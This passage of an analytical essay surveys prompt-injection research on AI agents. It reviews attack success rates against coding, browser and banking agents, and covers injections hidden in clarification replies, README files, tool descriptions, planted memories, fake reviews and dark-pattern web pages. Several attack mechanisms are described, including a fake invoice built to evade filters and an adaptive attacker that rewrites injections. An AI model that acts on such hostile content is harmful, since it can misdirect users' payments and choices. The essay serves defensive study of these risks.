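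Training probably matters a great deal. The coding setting doesn't protect a model by itself, since the coding attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended thinking succeeded 31.6% of the time on the first attempt and 87.5% of the time within 200 attempts. At one attempt, Sonnet 4.5 was easier to hijack when coding than in the graphical interface, where the rate was 19.0%, even though the graphical test used the stronger attacker. Opus 4.6 was easier to hijack in the graphical interface. Developers have strong commercial reasons to make coding agents safe and may have done more work on them, although the card doesn't report how much training went into each setting.

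The attackers' goals and the agent's possible actions also differed. An attacker may need a coding agent to run a suspicious command, whereas a few ordinary-looking clicks might be enough in a graphical interface. The graphical test was deliberately hard for the model, using a simplified scenario in which the agent could always find the injected text. Anthropic expects lower rates in real use.

The breadth of an agent's tasks doesn't match the results well. Coding agents do fairly open-ended work, although VentureBeat calls their environment constrained. They read files that strangers may have written, run commands, and often can't know their next step until they have seen the result of the last one. A browser agent may be broader still, since it can visit almost any site, yet in the February tests its rate was much closer to the coding agent's than to the graphical interface's.

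Even that ranking may not hold on a different test. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial summary of the system card for a later Anthropic model, reports an attack success rate of 80.41% for Opus 4.6 without safeguards in a newer browser test. In February, attacks on the same model had succeeded in only 2–3% of browser scenarios.

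## Does leaving a task open make attacks succeed more often?

Coding agents and browser agents differ in so many ways that comparing them reveals little about open-endedness itself. A more direct test would keep the agent the same and vary how much the user leaves it to decide. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *AutoDojo*. They sorted user tasks from the AgentDojo test environment by how much each request leaves to be determined by content the agent will read, then compared how often injections succeeded.

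### Three kinds of request

In a fully specified request, the user names the action and gives all its details, for example by asking the agent to change their address and including the new one. In a parameter-open request, the user names the action but the agent has to look up a detail, as when the user asks it to pay the bill in a particular file. In an action-open request, the user doesn't name the action and might instead ask the agent to do everything on a to-do list at a given web address.

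The table shows how often attacks succeeded against agents with no added defence. The attack was AgentDojo's standard static one, a message written as if the user were asking the agent to do something else first.

| Model | Fully specified | Parameter-open | Action-open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.3% | 63.9% | 87.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 36.2% | 54.6% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 13.4% | 25.2% | 45.8% |
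| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.6% | 8.0% | 25.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

On the first four models, attacks succeeded more often the more the user left open. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the static attack succeeded only once in 389 cases, too rarely to compare levels of openness. An adaptive attack succeeded seven times, all on parameter-open requests, where its success rate was 2.9%. It never succeeded in the 24 action-open cases, but fewer than one success would be expected there at the same rate, so this result doesn't show that openness is harmless for this model.

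### Only four open tasks

Those 24 cases come from four user tasks, each paired with several attacker goals. Ma and colleagues sorted the tasks by hand and acknowledge that others might sort some of them differently. One of the four only asks the agent to read a web page, which looks more like a fully specified request. Another tells the agent to read a file of landlord's notices and "follow the instructions precisely". If an attacker has added an instruction to that file, an agent that follows it is arguably doing what the user asked. The high success rate therefore reflects how much the user authorised as well as how easily the model is fooled.

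The three kinds of request are also unevenly spread across AgentDojo's settings. None of the travel tasks is action-open, and none of the Slack tasks is fully specified. Attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 71% of the time in the Slack setting but only 44% in the travel setting, so the setting could explain some of the apparent effect of openness.

By a rough calculation, the mix of settings accounts for less than half of the gap. If the kind of request made no difference and every case had the average success rate for its setting, attacks would succeed on about 69% of action-open requests and 49% of fully specified ones. That is a gap of 19 percentage points, compared with the 44 that Ma and colleagues measured. For Gemini-2.5-Flash, the mix accounts for 20 points out of 47. Openness, or something else about these tasks, would have to explain the rest. Banking is the only setting with all three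 kinds of request. Attack success rates there followed the same order, but it has only one action-open task.

Ma and colleagues left out AgentDojo's office workspace, which contains the email and calendar tasks. Its documents were so long that the agents completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's in 53% of cases. The results therefore don't cover the mail agent from the start of this comparison.

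Ma and colleagues repeated the test on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with more open-ended tasks, 12 of them action-open. On GPT-4o-mini, the static attack's success rate again rose with openness, from 23.6% for fully specified requests to 58.0% for parameter-open and 73.7% for action-open ones. On Gemini-2.5-Flash, it was 20.6% for fully specified requests, but higher for parameter-open requests (68.3%) than for action-open ones (57.0%). On AgentDyn's "daily life" tasks, success rates showed no clear order, and on GPT-4o-mini they were above 66% for every kind of request. Ma and colleagues suggest that this is because the agent made much the same tool calls whatever the user had asked, and so read much the same hostile text. If so, some of the effect in the other settings may come from what an open request leads the agent to read, rather than from the freedom it gives the agent to act.

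Without a defence, the most capable model tested, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, followed the static attack in fewer than 10% of cases, but its results weren't broken down by kind of request. The evidence that openness matters therefore comes mostly from small models. Attacking the same task written in all three ways would provide stronger evidence. For example, a user could get an agent to pay an electricity bill by giving it the amount and account number, by naming the file that contains the bill, or by asking it to deal with the day's post, which includes the bill.

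### A false bill with no command in it

Ma and colleagues' adaptive attacker starts with a few known injections and uses a language model to suggest why some worked better than others and to write new ones. It tests each new injection on several user tasks that lead the agent to read the same hostile text, and after six rounds it keeps the best. Its only feedback is how often each injection succeeds, so it has no information about what the user asked for or which defence the agent has.

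Against undefended agents, rewriting the injections often did no better than the static attack. On GPT-4o-mini, it succeeded 52.4% of the time overall, compared with 58.6% for the static attack. Blunt commands already worked well on that model, and the attacker wasn't allowed to reuse the injections it had started with. Rewriting helped much more when a filter removed text that looked like a command.

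In one example, a user asks a banking agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The static attack adds a paragraph of instructions to the file, and the filter deletes most of it. The adaptive attack adds text that looks like part of the invoice, with a small fee and the attacker's account as the payee. The filter leaves this text in because none of it reads as an instruction, and the agent pays the attacker. The user has already told the agent to pay whatever the bill says, so the attacker doesn't need to give it a command.

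This attack would be much harder if the user had stated the amount and the account number, because the false details would contradict the request. It would be easier if the user had asked the agent to work through a to-do list, since the attacker could add a whole new task. The adaptive attack against the same filter on GPT-4o-mini succeeded on 17.3% of fully specified requests and 54.2% of action-open ones.

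### Asking the user for a missing detail

An agent that isn't sure what its user wants can ask. Asking should make it safer by leaving it less to guess, but the answer is also new input that could carry an attack.

Sehwag, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *ASPI*, tested whether an agent is easier to attack when it asks the user for missing information. They took 728 pairs of user tasks and attacker goals from AgentDojo and deleted one necessary detail from each request. For example, a question about the user's next yoga class no longer mentioned yoga. The agent then had to ask the user for the detail through a tool. In some runs, the attacker's text was in an ordinary tool result, such as an email. In others, it was in the reply to the agent's question, along with the correct answer.

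The table shows the attack success rates for seven of the ten models.

| Model | Complete request, attack in tool result | Incomplete request, attack in tool result | Incomplete request, attack in reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 65.4% | 50.9% | 77.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.1% | 12.2% | 63.1% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 2.2% | 7.4% | 35.7% |
| o3 | 1.8% | 1.5% | 34.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.0% |
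| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.1% | 2.6% | 2.2% |

The paper's main comparison is between the first and last columns. Attacks in the reply succeeded more often against every model except Claude Opus 4.7. But this comparison changes two things at once: the request is incomplete, and the attack arrives by a different route.

To isolate the effect of having to ask a question, Sehwag and colleagues left the attack in the tool result and changed only whether the agent had to ask one. On matched cases, the attack success rate rose by 5.0 percentage points for Gemini-3-Flash and 2.3 for Gemini-3.1-Pro. It fell for three models, including by 16.1 points for DeepSeek V3.2, and showed no clear change for the other five. An incomplete request therefore didn't consistently make agents more likely to follow hostile text in their tool results. Most of the increase came from putting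 the attack in the reply to the agent's question.

That makes sense, because the agent asked for the reply, needs information from it and has reason to think the user wrote it. Developers train models to do what users ask. When the researchers added the attacker's goal to the user's original request, even Claude Opus 4.7 carried it out in 75.7% of cases.

The attacker still has to get text into the reply, for example by editing a shared document that the user copies the answer from, or by responding in a Slack channel where the agent asks its question. The risk is much lower if only the user can reply and types the answer from memory. Part of the measured increase may come from better wording, since a language model wrote each hostile reply to fit the agent's question.

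### Where the agent finds the text

*Where You Inject Matters* also suggests that the route affects whether an attack succeeds. The paper tested the same hostile instruction in different places and counted only the runs in which the agent read it. A coding agent running GPT-5.4 followed the instruction 2.6 times as often when it was in a README or to-do file as when it was in a code or data file. A README normally explains how to work on a project, so a coding agent has good reason to follow its instructions.

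In a separate set of tool-using tasks, GPT-5.4 openly rejected only a third of the injections that failed and ignored the rest. Attacks may often fail simply because the hostile text seems unrelated to the agent's task. If so, open-ended requests would weaken that protection, because more of what the agent reads could plausibly be part of the task. This explanation would fit Ma and colleagues' results, but neither study tested it directly.

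The most dangerous sources vary by model. In the tool-using tasks, GPT-4o was most vulnerable to text in web pages, local files and reviews, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was more vulnerable to text in shared documents and calendar entries. The differences between models were larger than most of the differences between sources. On the coding tasks, the same instruction succeeded 67.0% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro, 12.2% against GPT-5.4 and 0.6% against GPT-5.6. An agent that reads many kinds of sources but runs on a resistant model could therefore be safer than one that reads a single source but runs on a vulnerable model.

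### Longer tasks

The placement experiments also tested task length, which is another kind of openness. The researchers built coding tasks from one, two to three, or four to five smaller tasks, then put a hostile instruction in one of the files. When GPT-5.4 read the instruction, it followed it 23.8% of the time in tasks with one part, 12.2% in those with two or three, and 10.7% in those with four or five. This is the opposite of what we would expect if broader agents were more vulnerable.

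A long task can still be riskier overall if the agent meets more hostile text. Suppose an agent reads three hostile files during a long task, each with a 10.7% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.107)³ ≈ 29%

which is higher than the 23.8% for one hostile file in a short task. Whether length is dangerous therefore depends on how quickly the number of hostile items grows, which this experiment didn't measure.

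Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ECLIPSE*, report much higher success rates on long tasks, but for a different attack. Their attacker is the agent's user, who also controls the descriptions and outputs of some of the agent's tools. This could happen if a company installed a tool that the attacker had published. The test set has 120 harmful tasks, such as stealing data or disabling security monitoring, which take an average of 5.5 tool calls.

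The attacking program plans a sequence of tool calls in a simulation. It then writes a request that makes the work sound routine, and edits the tool descriptions so that each step seems to lead naturally to the next. If the agent strays from the plan, the program adds a hint to the tool's output. With no external filter, the attack succeeded 96.7% of the time against an agent running DeepSeek, 93.3% against Claude Opus 4.8 and 77.5% against Claude Sonnet 5. With a language-model filter, the rate for DeepSeek fell to 69.2%.

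These results show that an attacker can hide a harmful goal by spreading it over many ordinary-looking steps, but not that length itself makes attacks succeed more often. Zhao and colleagues also ran the attack on a benchmark with shorter tasks, where it succeeded 58.1% of the time against DeepSeek with the filter. That rate is 11 percentage points lower than on the longer tasks, but the tasks in the two benchmarks differ in more than length. Of the five other attacks they tried under the same conditions, two did better on the long tasks, two on the short ones, and one succeeded 0.8% of the time on both.

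Control of the tools probably mattered more than the length of the task. When the attacker could write the request but not alter any tools, the attack success rate on the long tasks fell from 69.2% to 27.5%. A stranger who sends a hostile email can neither write the request nor alter the tools.

Some attacks depend on a long interaction, so a test that gives the attacker only one message would miss them. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five kinds, including ones that gradually shift an agent's objective, in 644 test cases across 28 simulated environments. Agents were highly susceptible, and defences designed for a single exchange didn't reliably stop the attacks.

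### Memories that outlast a session

Hostile text can also stay in an agent's memory and affect later sessions, as in the ZombieAgent attack on ChatGPT. ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?* describes a simpler demonstration by the security company Forcepoint. In it, a travel assistant visits a web page with hidden text and saves a false claim about a booking provider. When the user later asks for travel advice, the assistant recommends the attacker's fake company.

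An attack of this kind has to pass three stages, which *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) measures separately. The agent has to save the hostile information, retrieve it during a later task, and then use it. The chance of success is therefore

P(saved) × P(retrieved, if saved) × P(used, if retrieved)

The first stage was easy in the tests so far. In *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), attackers got a hostile memory saved 98% of the time on average. The exceptions were two memory systems that rewrite material before saving it, because the rewriting sometimes removed the attack. At the last stage, the agent acted on the memory 60% of the time on average.

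*Hidden in Memory* (2026) also tested commercial assistants. The attack planted the intended memory in 24 of 25 attempts each on ChatGPT running GPT-5.4 and on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Whether a planted memory later had any effect depended heavily on what the user asked. The table shows the range of success rates across models for the whole attack, which the paper measured in separate end-to-end tests.

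| Later request | Changed what the model said or advised | Changed what the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the attacker's goal | 41.0–73.9% | 3.0–66.0% |
| Far from the attacker's goal | 0.0–1.0% | 0.0–5.0% |

Much of the difference comes from how often the memory system retrieved the hostile memory. In the tests of agents' actions, it did so for 94–98% of requests close to the attacker's goal and 13–18% of distant ones.

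A narrow agent may therefore retrieve a false memory more often than a broad one. Almost every request to a travel assistant is about travel, so a false memory about a booking provider would usually be relevant. A general assistant with the same memory would seldom retrieve it, because most of its user's requests would be about something else. But a general assistant reads more sources that could plant a memory, and attackers can target more of its tasks. None of these experiments compared the two kinds of assistant, so it isn't clear which effect is larger.

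The way an agent handles its memory also affects how often attacks succeed. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) compared two open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, and found Hermes much more vulnerable to every class of attack. Hermes saves information more freely and copies its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, so a hostile memory doesn't have to match the user's request to be loaded. The paper concludes that agents are easier to poison in proportion to how freely they save and retrieve memories. That is plausible, but a comparison of only two agents, which differ in several ways, isn't enough to show that the relationship is proportional.

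Repeated use can turn a small risk into a large one. If a saved memory has a 3% chance of taking effect in any one session, the chance that it does so at least once in 30 independent sessions is 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60%. The attacker doesn't have to do anything after the first session. *MemoryDojo* (2026) benchmarks this situation by giving the attacker control of one tool result before the agent carries on with a series of ordinary tasks. A test that stops at the end of the first session would miss an attack that succeeded a week later.

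### Which kinds of breadth have measured effects

An agent can be broad in at least five ways, and the evidence about how each affects the success of attacks is uneven.

| Kind of breadth | Evidence |
|---|---|
| More left to the agent's discretion | Attacks usually succeeded more often on small models, but there were few fully open tasks |
| More sources | Success rates differed greatly between sources; the total effect of adding sources is mostly argued from arithmetic |
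| Longer runs | Success per hostile item fell in one coding test; memory can extend an attack into later sessions |
| More tools | Jailbreak tests gave mixed results; the effect on injections is mostly argued |
| More kinds of task | No direct test |

The gap in the last row matters most, because handling many kinds of task is what people usually mean by "general-purpose". AutoDojo varied how much a user's request left open, but not how many kinds of request the agent could handle. An agent that can do fifty kinds of job might be no easier to hijack than an otherwise identical agent that can do one, if both get the same precise request and read the same files.

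## Can agents be misled by content that contains no hidden commands?

Most of the attacks in the experiments so far contained a command for the agent to follow. The fake invoice details that led a banking agent to pay a stranger contained no command, so a rule against following instructions in documents would not have prevented the payment. An agent that shops, does research or negotiates has to let what it reads change its choices. For example, an agent booking a hotel reads reviews to help it decide which hotel to book, so a dishonest hotel owner can write a review that changes the agent's choice.

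### Invented safety warnings

Zendel, Levy and colleagues tested this in *Voluntary Servitude* (2026) on agents that recommend travel services, such as diving centres and taxi drivers. Each agent read a page of reviews, a quarter of which the attacker had written. The attacker's reviews described an invented danger at the established businesses and recommended a business the attacker owned. They urged readers to choose it, as genuine reviews often do, but contained no instructions to an AI.

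When the planted text invented a danger at rival businesses, the agents chose the attacker's business for 60.4% of requests, almost as often as when the attacker planted commands (66.0%). Without any planted text, they chose it for 0.7%. Agents given the invented danger usually ruled out the other businesses as unsafe, which left only the attacker's. Reviews accusing the rivals of unethical conduct worked only 8.2% of the time, about as often as reviews praising the attacker's business.

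Filters widened the gap in effectiveness between false warnings and commands. One injection detector let through 54% of the commands and 100% of the false warnings, and with it in place the warnings were 1.7 times as effective as the commands. Another let through 16% of the commands and 78% of the warnings, and the warnings were 4.4 times as effective.

Most of the models were small or cheap, and the attack's success rate ranged from 22.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 86.5% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. But the attack also worked on commercial browser agents reading a live page, each tested in 20 trials. Microsoft's Edge with Copilot and Brave's assistant chose the attacker's business every time. Perplexity's Comet chose it in 60% of trials, and OpenAI's Codex browser in 20%.

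### Commands that stay close to the task

An attacker can exploit the same weakness with an injected command for something close to what the user wanted. Gong, Wang and colleagues call this near-target injection in *On Task, Off Track* (2026). Suppose a user asks for an announcement of a 10 a.m. workshop, and an attacker has added an instruction in the planning notes to write 11 a.m. instead. If the agent follows it, the user still gets an announcement, and nothing about it looks odd.

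Gong and colleagues gave a language model the user's request and a correct result to distort, and had it write such commands. They tested seven models on document tasks, such as answering a question or summarising an article, and on agent tasks from AgentDojo. The table shows how often at least one of three commands worked.

| Model | Documents: unrelated goal | Documents: near-target error | AgentDojo: unrelated goal | AgentDojo: near-target error |
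|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3% | 9.6% | 1.5% | 10.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4% | 19.2% | 1.5% | 7.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4% | 33.0% | 2.3% | 32.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.9% | 35.7% | 4.4% | 27.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.1% | 36.2% | 1.5% | 16.4% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 3.2% | 36.7% | 1.6% | 21.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.5% | 51.3% | 5.9% | 32.2% |

Meta-SecAlign had special training against prompt injection, which seems to have taught it mainly to reject commands that obviously abandon the task.

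Many of these errors would be useless to an attacker. One AgentDojo command moved a recurring payment by a day, and another raised it from 50 to 51. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that near-target commands help an attacker with a fixed aim, such as stealing a password. On document tasks, commands seeking a harmful result succeeded less often, at rates from 4.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 32.8% for DeepSeek.

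The document tasks are narrow jobs, although general models did them. Every model except Gemini made the error the attacker wanted more often on these tasks than on AgentDojo. The two settings measured success differently, so this doesn't show that narrow jobs are more dangerous, but it gives no sign that a narrow job protects a model against this kind of attack.

### When the user gets what they asked for

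A near-target attack can serve the attacker and still leave the user satisfied. In *Who Pays the Price?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) call this "stealthy parasitism". The team, led from Nanyang Technological University, built StakeBench, a benchmark set in a simulated online shop, and sorted attacks by whether they harmed the user, a seller or the shop itself. They tested two browser agents, each with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Indirect attacks, mostly instructions hidden in product reviews, succeeded in 42–69% of runs, depending on the agent and model.

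StakeBench scores whether an attack succeeded separately from whether it disrupted the user's task. Attacks aimed at users succeeded in about 50% of runs, but the task went wrong in only about 19%. So in at least about 31% of runs, the attack succeeded and the task still went right, which is stealthy parasitism. A user who only checked that the order had gone through would have missed all of these attacks.

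The attack worked better when the attacker's aim was closer to the user's. When a review promoted another product in the category the user was shopping for, the two agents bought it in 71% and 79% of runs, compared with 31% and 28% when the product was from a different category. This fits the earlier suggestion that agents often ignore injections that seem unrelated to the task.

In one small StakeBench experiment, Wang and colleagues added false promotional claims, but no instructions, to the picture of a 15-can pack of Diet Pepsi and left the page's text unchanged. The agent chose that pack in 77% of runs, up from 10%. When the page also displayed a low rating for the pack, the agent chose it in 23% of runs.

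### Markets where agents deal with agents

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft project, simulated a market in which some agents shopped on behalf of customers and others sold on behalf of restaurants and building contractors. Some businesses' descriptions included fake awards, false claims of popularity or scare stories about competitors. Others included injected commands.

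Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted practically all of the manipulation. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, though a strong injection had some effect on Gemini. Injections often led GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, to send all their payments to the manipulative business. The two small models also paid more to businesses that made false claims about awards or popularity. Sonnet 4.5's result is encouraging, but the attacks were crude sales tactics in capital letters, and nobody adapted them after they failed.

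A seller could also exploit all the models without lying, because they accepted the first offer they received 60–100% of the time and almost never waited for the third. A restaurant could therefore win more customers by replying faster than by cooking better. Longer lists of search results led to worse purchases too. When the list grew from three businesses to 100, the benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Reading more sources can evidently harm an agent's decisions even when none is hostile.

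Exaggeration can also arise without anyone planning it. In *Toolflation* (2026), agents selling software tools were told only to compete, and under every model they came to promise more than the tools could deliver. With one model, the claims became so inflated that buyers chose tools by their position in the list.

### Deceptive web pages, tested on agents and people

For decades, websites have used "dark patterns", designs that steer people into choices they didn't intend, such as a pre-ticked box for expensive delivery. These designs allow a direct comparison between agents and people, but the two main studies disagree.

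*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested agents on 600 tasks on artificial websites and 100 on saved copies of real ones, with 200 people for comparison. *SusBench* (2025) inserted dark patterns into 55 live websites and compared agents with 29 people. The table shows how often agents and people fell for the dark patterns in each study. The *DECEPTICON* figures cover only the artificial websites.

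| | *DECEPTICON* | *SusBench* |
|---|---|---|
| People | 31.0% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5 | 70.8% | 31.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.6% | 36.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.3% | 34.0–37.6% |

People did about equally badly in both studies, so the disagreement is about the agents. Cuvin and colleagues used the results of an AI agent's attempts to make their artificial designs harder, which may have tuned the designs to agents' weaknesses. That can't fully explain the disagreement, because agents did almost as badly on the copies of real websites.

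The tasks may matter more. GPT-5 fell for 88.6% of the fake signs of popularity in *DECEPTICON* but only 6.7% in *SusBench*. In *SusBench*, a typical design of this type promoted a free trial unrelated to the user's errand, and the agent could click "No, thanks". *DECEPTICON* includes requests such as buying the "best" air fryer, where it makes sense to consider popularity. Nobody has directly tested whether this explains the gap, but if it does, agents resist distractions about as well as people do but are much easier to mislead about a choice the user has left to them.

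Yang, Cheng and Xie (2026) report in *Before Acting, Change the State* that an undefended agent running a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, was still misled in 29.5% of test cases with one dark pattern and 54.4% of those with several.

### Search rankings and star ratings

Search engines and recommendation systems have narrow jobs, but spammers and fake reviewers have attacked them for as long as they have existed. Zendel and colleagues measured how often two search methods retrieved a page containing an attacker's reviews. Two of the nine or ten pages in each collection had such reviews, so picking at random would put one first about 21% of the time. BM25, a standard formula that scores pages by the words they share with the query, put one first for 59% of queries. A "dense" retriever, which compares numerical representations of meaning, put one first for 1%. When each method returned five pages,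 at least one contained the attacker's reviews for 98% of queries with BM25 and 70% with the dense retriever.

The attacker hadn't tuned the reviews to either method, and the pages might have ranked just as high without the reviews. But the results show that two systems with the same narrow job can differ greatly in how much hostile text they pass on. When BM25 ranked a page with planted reviews first, the agent reading it chose the attacker's business 62% of the time.

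A system that ranks businesses by average rating has one real advantage over an agent, which is that it limits the influence of each review. Suppose a diving centre has 116 genuine reviews averaging 4.5 stars, and an attacker adds four one-star reviews. The average becomes

(116 × 4.5 + 4 × 1) / 120 ≈ 4.4

so the centre loses about a tenth of a star. Zendel and colleagues also tried four planted reviews on a page of 120, and the agents chose the attacker's business 74% of the time. The agents could understand what the reviews alleged, so a few accounts of serious danger outweighed more than a hundred ordinary ones. That would be the right response if the accounts were true, and the average rating would hide the danger.

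An attacker can still shift an average by posting enough fake reviews. Review platforms therefore also check which accounts post together and when. Zendel and colleagues cite research on Yelp in which reviewers' behaviour identified suspect reviews much better than the reviews' wording did. An agent that sees only the text of a page has no information about that behaviour.

### When persuasion becomes manipulation

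These studies use different standards for calling an agent's choice wrong. Bansal and colleagues could calculate whether a choice was wrong because they had invented the customers. They set the value of a purchase to the customer at twice the average price if it met every requirement and at zero otherwise, then subtracted the price paid. If a meal costs $12 on average, an agent that buys it for $10 at a restaurant with the required outdoor seating scores 24 − 10 = $14. Buying it for $8 at a restaurant without outdoor seating scores −$8. Real users rarely state all their requirements, let alone what each is worth to them.

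Zendel and colleagues instead compared the agent's choice with the one it would otherwise have made. This works in an experiment where the researchers know the planted reviews are false. It is too broad as a general definition of manipulation, because an honest review or a good advertisement also changes choices.

Cuvin and colleagues distinguish dark patterns from advertising by the intent to deceive. An attacker can deceive an agent even with a listing in which every word is true. Davidson, Šakota and colleagues (2026), in *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads*, describe a seller who truthfully states that a product contains no "blizyester", a substance the seller made up. The agent looks the word up, finds pages the seller planted that link it to dementia, and gives a lower rating to every product without the same assurance. Davidson and colleagues surveyed 15 online platforms. All required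 sellers' claims about their own products to be true, but none had a rule against content designed to steer a customer's agent.

A better test might be whether the user would still accept the choice after learning what the agent had read, who wrote it and why. The blizyester scheme fails this test, while an honest advertisement passes. The test also covers the first-offer habit, which many users would accept for a taxi but not for a new roof. But it doesn't cover harm to anyone other than the user. In a case of stealthy parasitism, the user may be happy with the product even though a competing seller lost a sale to a planted review.

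### Does broad knowledge help?

A broad agent can check a suspicious claim against other sources, which a simple ranking formula can't do. OpenAI expects that a maximally intelligent model would resist social engineering better than a person would.

The best evidence that checking helps comes from Zendel and colleagues. They added an instruction telling the agent not to reject a business on safety grounds without independent support, and to distrust warnings that appeared in few sources or closely resembled one another. The attack's success rate fell from 68.4% to 3.6% across three models. The agents still mentioned the danger in nearly every answer but rarely acted on it. They were evidently able to weigh the evidence but hadn't done so without being told.

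Results were more mixed in StakeBench, where Wang and colleagues paired a hostile review with a star rating that contradicted it. The attack's success rate fell from 56% to 19% with GPT-5 but stayed at 86% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A real attacker, however, would choose a rating that matched the review.

The blizyester experiments are evidence against having agents check claims by searching, because the search itself exposes the agent to the attack. Davidson and colleagues supplied the false search result themselves instead of planting pages on the web. Given that result, the Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked the seller's item higher in most of the four categories tested, which included beauty products and job advertisements. GPT-5.4 and the Grok models mostly didn't. Without a search tool, the claim had little effect on any model. Each company's stronger model was also more likely than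 its weaker one to look the word up.

An agent also can't simply distrust unfamiliar words. When asked directly, most models recognised the invented terms as fake, but they were also suspicious of real terms that had come into use since February 2026. Given one new real term and one invented term, they would rate the real one as more genuine only 56–71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An agent that rejected everything it didn't recognise would also ignore warnings about newly discovered hazards.

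Checking other sources helps only if they are independent. Suppose any one safety warning has a 10% chance of being invented. Four independent warnings would all be inventions only 0.01% of the time, but if one person posted all four, the chance is still 10%. Zendel and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knew their rule and spread the false warning across more accounts and sites, in more varied wording. They also didn't measure how often the rule leads an agent to dismiss a true warning. If only one customer has noticed that a diving centre's air tanks are faulty, an agent following the rule may still book the centre.

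## Is resisting attack the same as coping with unfamiliar conditions?

An agent can go wrong without anyone attacking it. A website may change its layout, a supplier may send an invoice in an odd format, or a search tool may return an incomplete answer. Engineers call a system "robust" if it copes with such conditions, and also if it resists attack. If the two abilities went together, broad training would be a defence against attack, because a model that has seen many kinds of input should cope better with a new one.

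### Three kinds of error

Let P be the distribution of inputs that a system was trained on, Q a shifted distribution that it meets in use, and A the set of inputs that an attacker can get it to read. Let E be the set of inputs that the system gets wrong. Then:

- the average error on the training distribution, R(P), is the probability that a random input from P is in E
- the average error on the shifted distribution, R(Q), is the probability that a random input from Q is in E
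- the worst error under attack, W(A), is 1 if A contains even one input from E, and 0 if it contains none

For a mail agent, P might be the emails in its training data, Q the emails that reach a Danish law firm this year, and A every email that anyone could write to that firm.

If the system makes any errors on Q, and the attacker can send any input Q can produce, then W(A) must be 1. But W(A) can be 1 even when R(Q) is tiny.

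Almost any useful system would have a W(A) of 1 if the attacker could send anything, so researchers limit the attacker. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) let the attacker move an image only a short distance ε from the original, and measured the share of images that have no error within that distance. Tests of agents usually limit the number of attempts instead.

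### One bad input in 10,000

Suppose a mail agent mistakes a sentence in an email for an instruction from its user once in every 10,000 emails. If it read 4,000 emails a month, it would make this mistake about once every two and a half months. If a change in the kind of mail it received tripled the rate, the mistake would happen a little more than once a month. Most would do little harm, because the sentence would be something like "please move our call to Tuesday".

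An attacker who knows which email causes the mistake can send it to every user of the agent, and the failure rate on those emails is 100%. The attacker also chooses the instruction in the email.

An attacker who tried random emails would need about 6,900 attempts for a 50% chance of finding that email, but one who learns from near misses may need far fewer. Ordinary testing is a poor way for the developer to find it first, because a tester who tries 10,000 typical emails has a 37% chance of missing it.

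### Broad training and a broad role

Breadth can move these quantities in opposite directions. Training on varied data makes more of the possible shifts familiar, which lowers R(Q). Giving the system a wider role adds inputs to A, so the worst case over A either stays the same or gets worse.

Suppose strangers can send a narrow system a million different inputs, and it gets one in 1,000 wrong. They can send a broad system 100 million, and it gets one in 10,000 wrong. The broad system's error rate is a tenth of the narrow system's, but it gets 10,000 possible inputs wrong, compared with 1,000 for the narrow system. An attacker who guesses at random would still do better against the narrow system, but one who searches cleverly, or who needs a particular kind of mistake, may do better against the broad one.

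Developers can separate the two effects by giving a broadly trained model a narrow role, such as filtering spam. This should keep the benefit of varied training without enlarging A. But broad training can also add new mistakes to E, as it did in the image model CLIP.

### Image classifiers and unfamiliar photographs

The most careful measurements come from image classifiers that are now several years old. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 models built for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, under 213 conditions. Some conditions were natural shifts, which used unaltered pictures from a different source, and others used pictures altered by noise, blur or deliberate attacks.

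Comparing robustness is awkward because a better classifier tends to do better on everything. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second is more accurate on both tests but loses 14 points to the shift, while the first loses only five. They therefore defined effective robustness as

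ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

where acc₁ is a model's accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted test, and β(acc₁) is the shifted accuracy that ordinary models with the same acc₁ reach. If ordinary models that score 90% on the standard test score 79% on the shifted one, the second model has an effective robustness of −3 points.

Very little raised this number. Training on larger and more varied data was the only method that helped with several natural shifts, though not reliably. In the best case it cut the accuracy loss on a re-collected version of the ImageNet test from 8.6 points to 7.5, but one model trained on 300 times as many images as usual showed no improvement. Taori and colleagues also trained models on 125, 250 or 500 classes. The number of classes changed a model's accuracy but not its effective robustness. This experiment is about as close as the image research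 comes to testing whether giving a system a broader job helps it cope with unfamiliar conditions.

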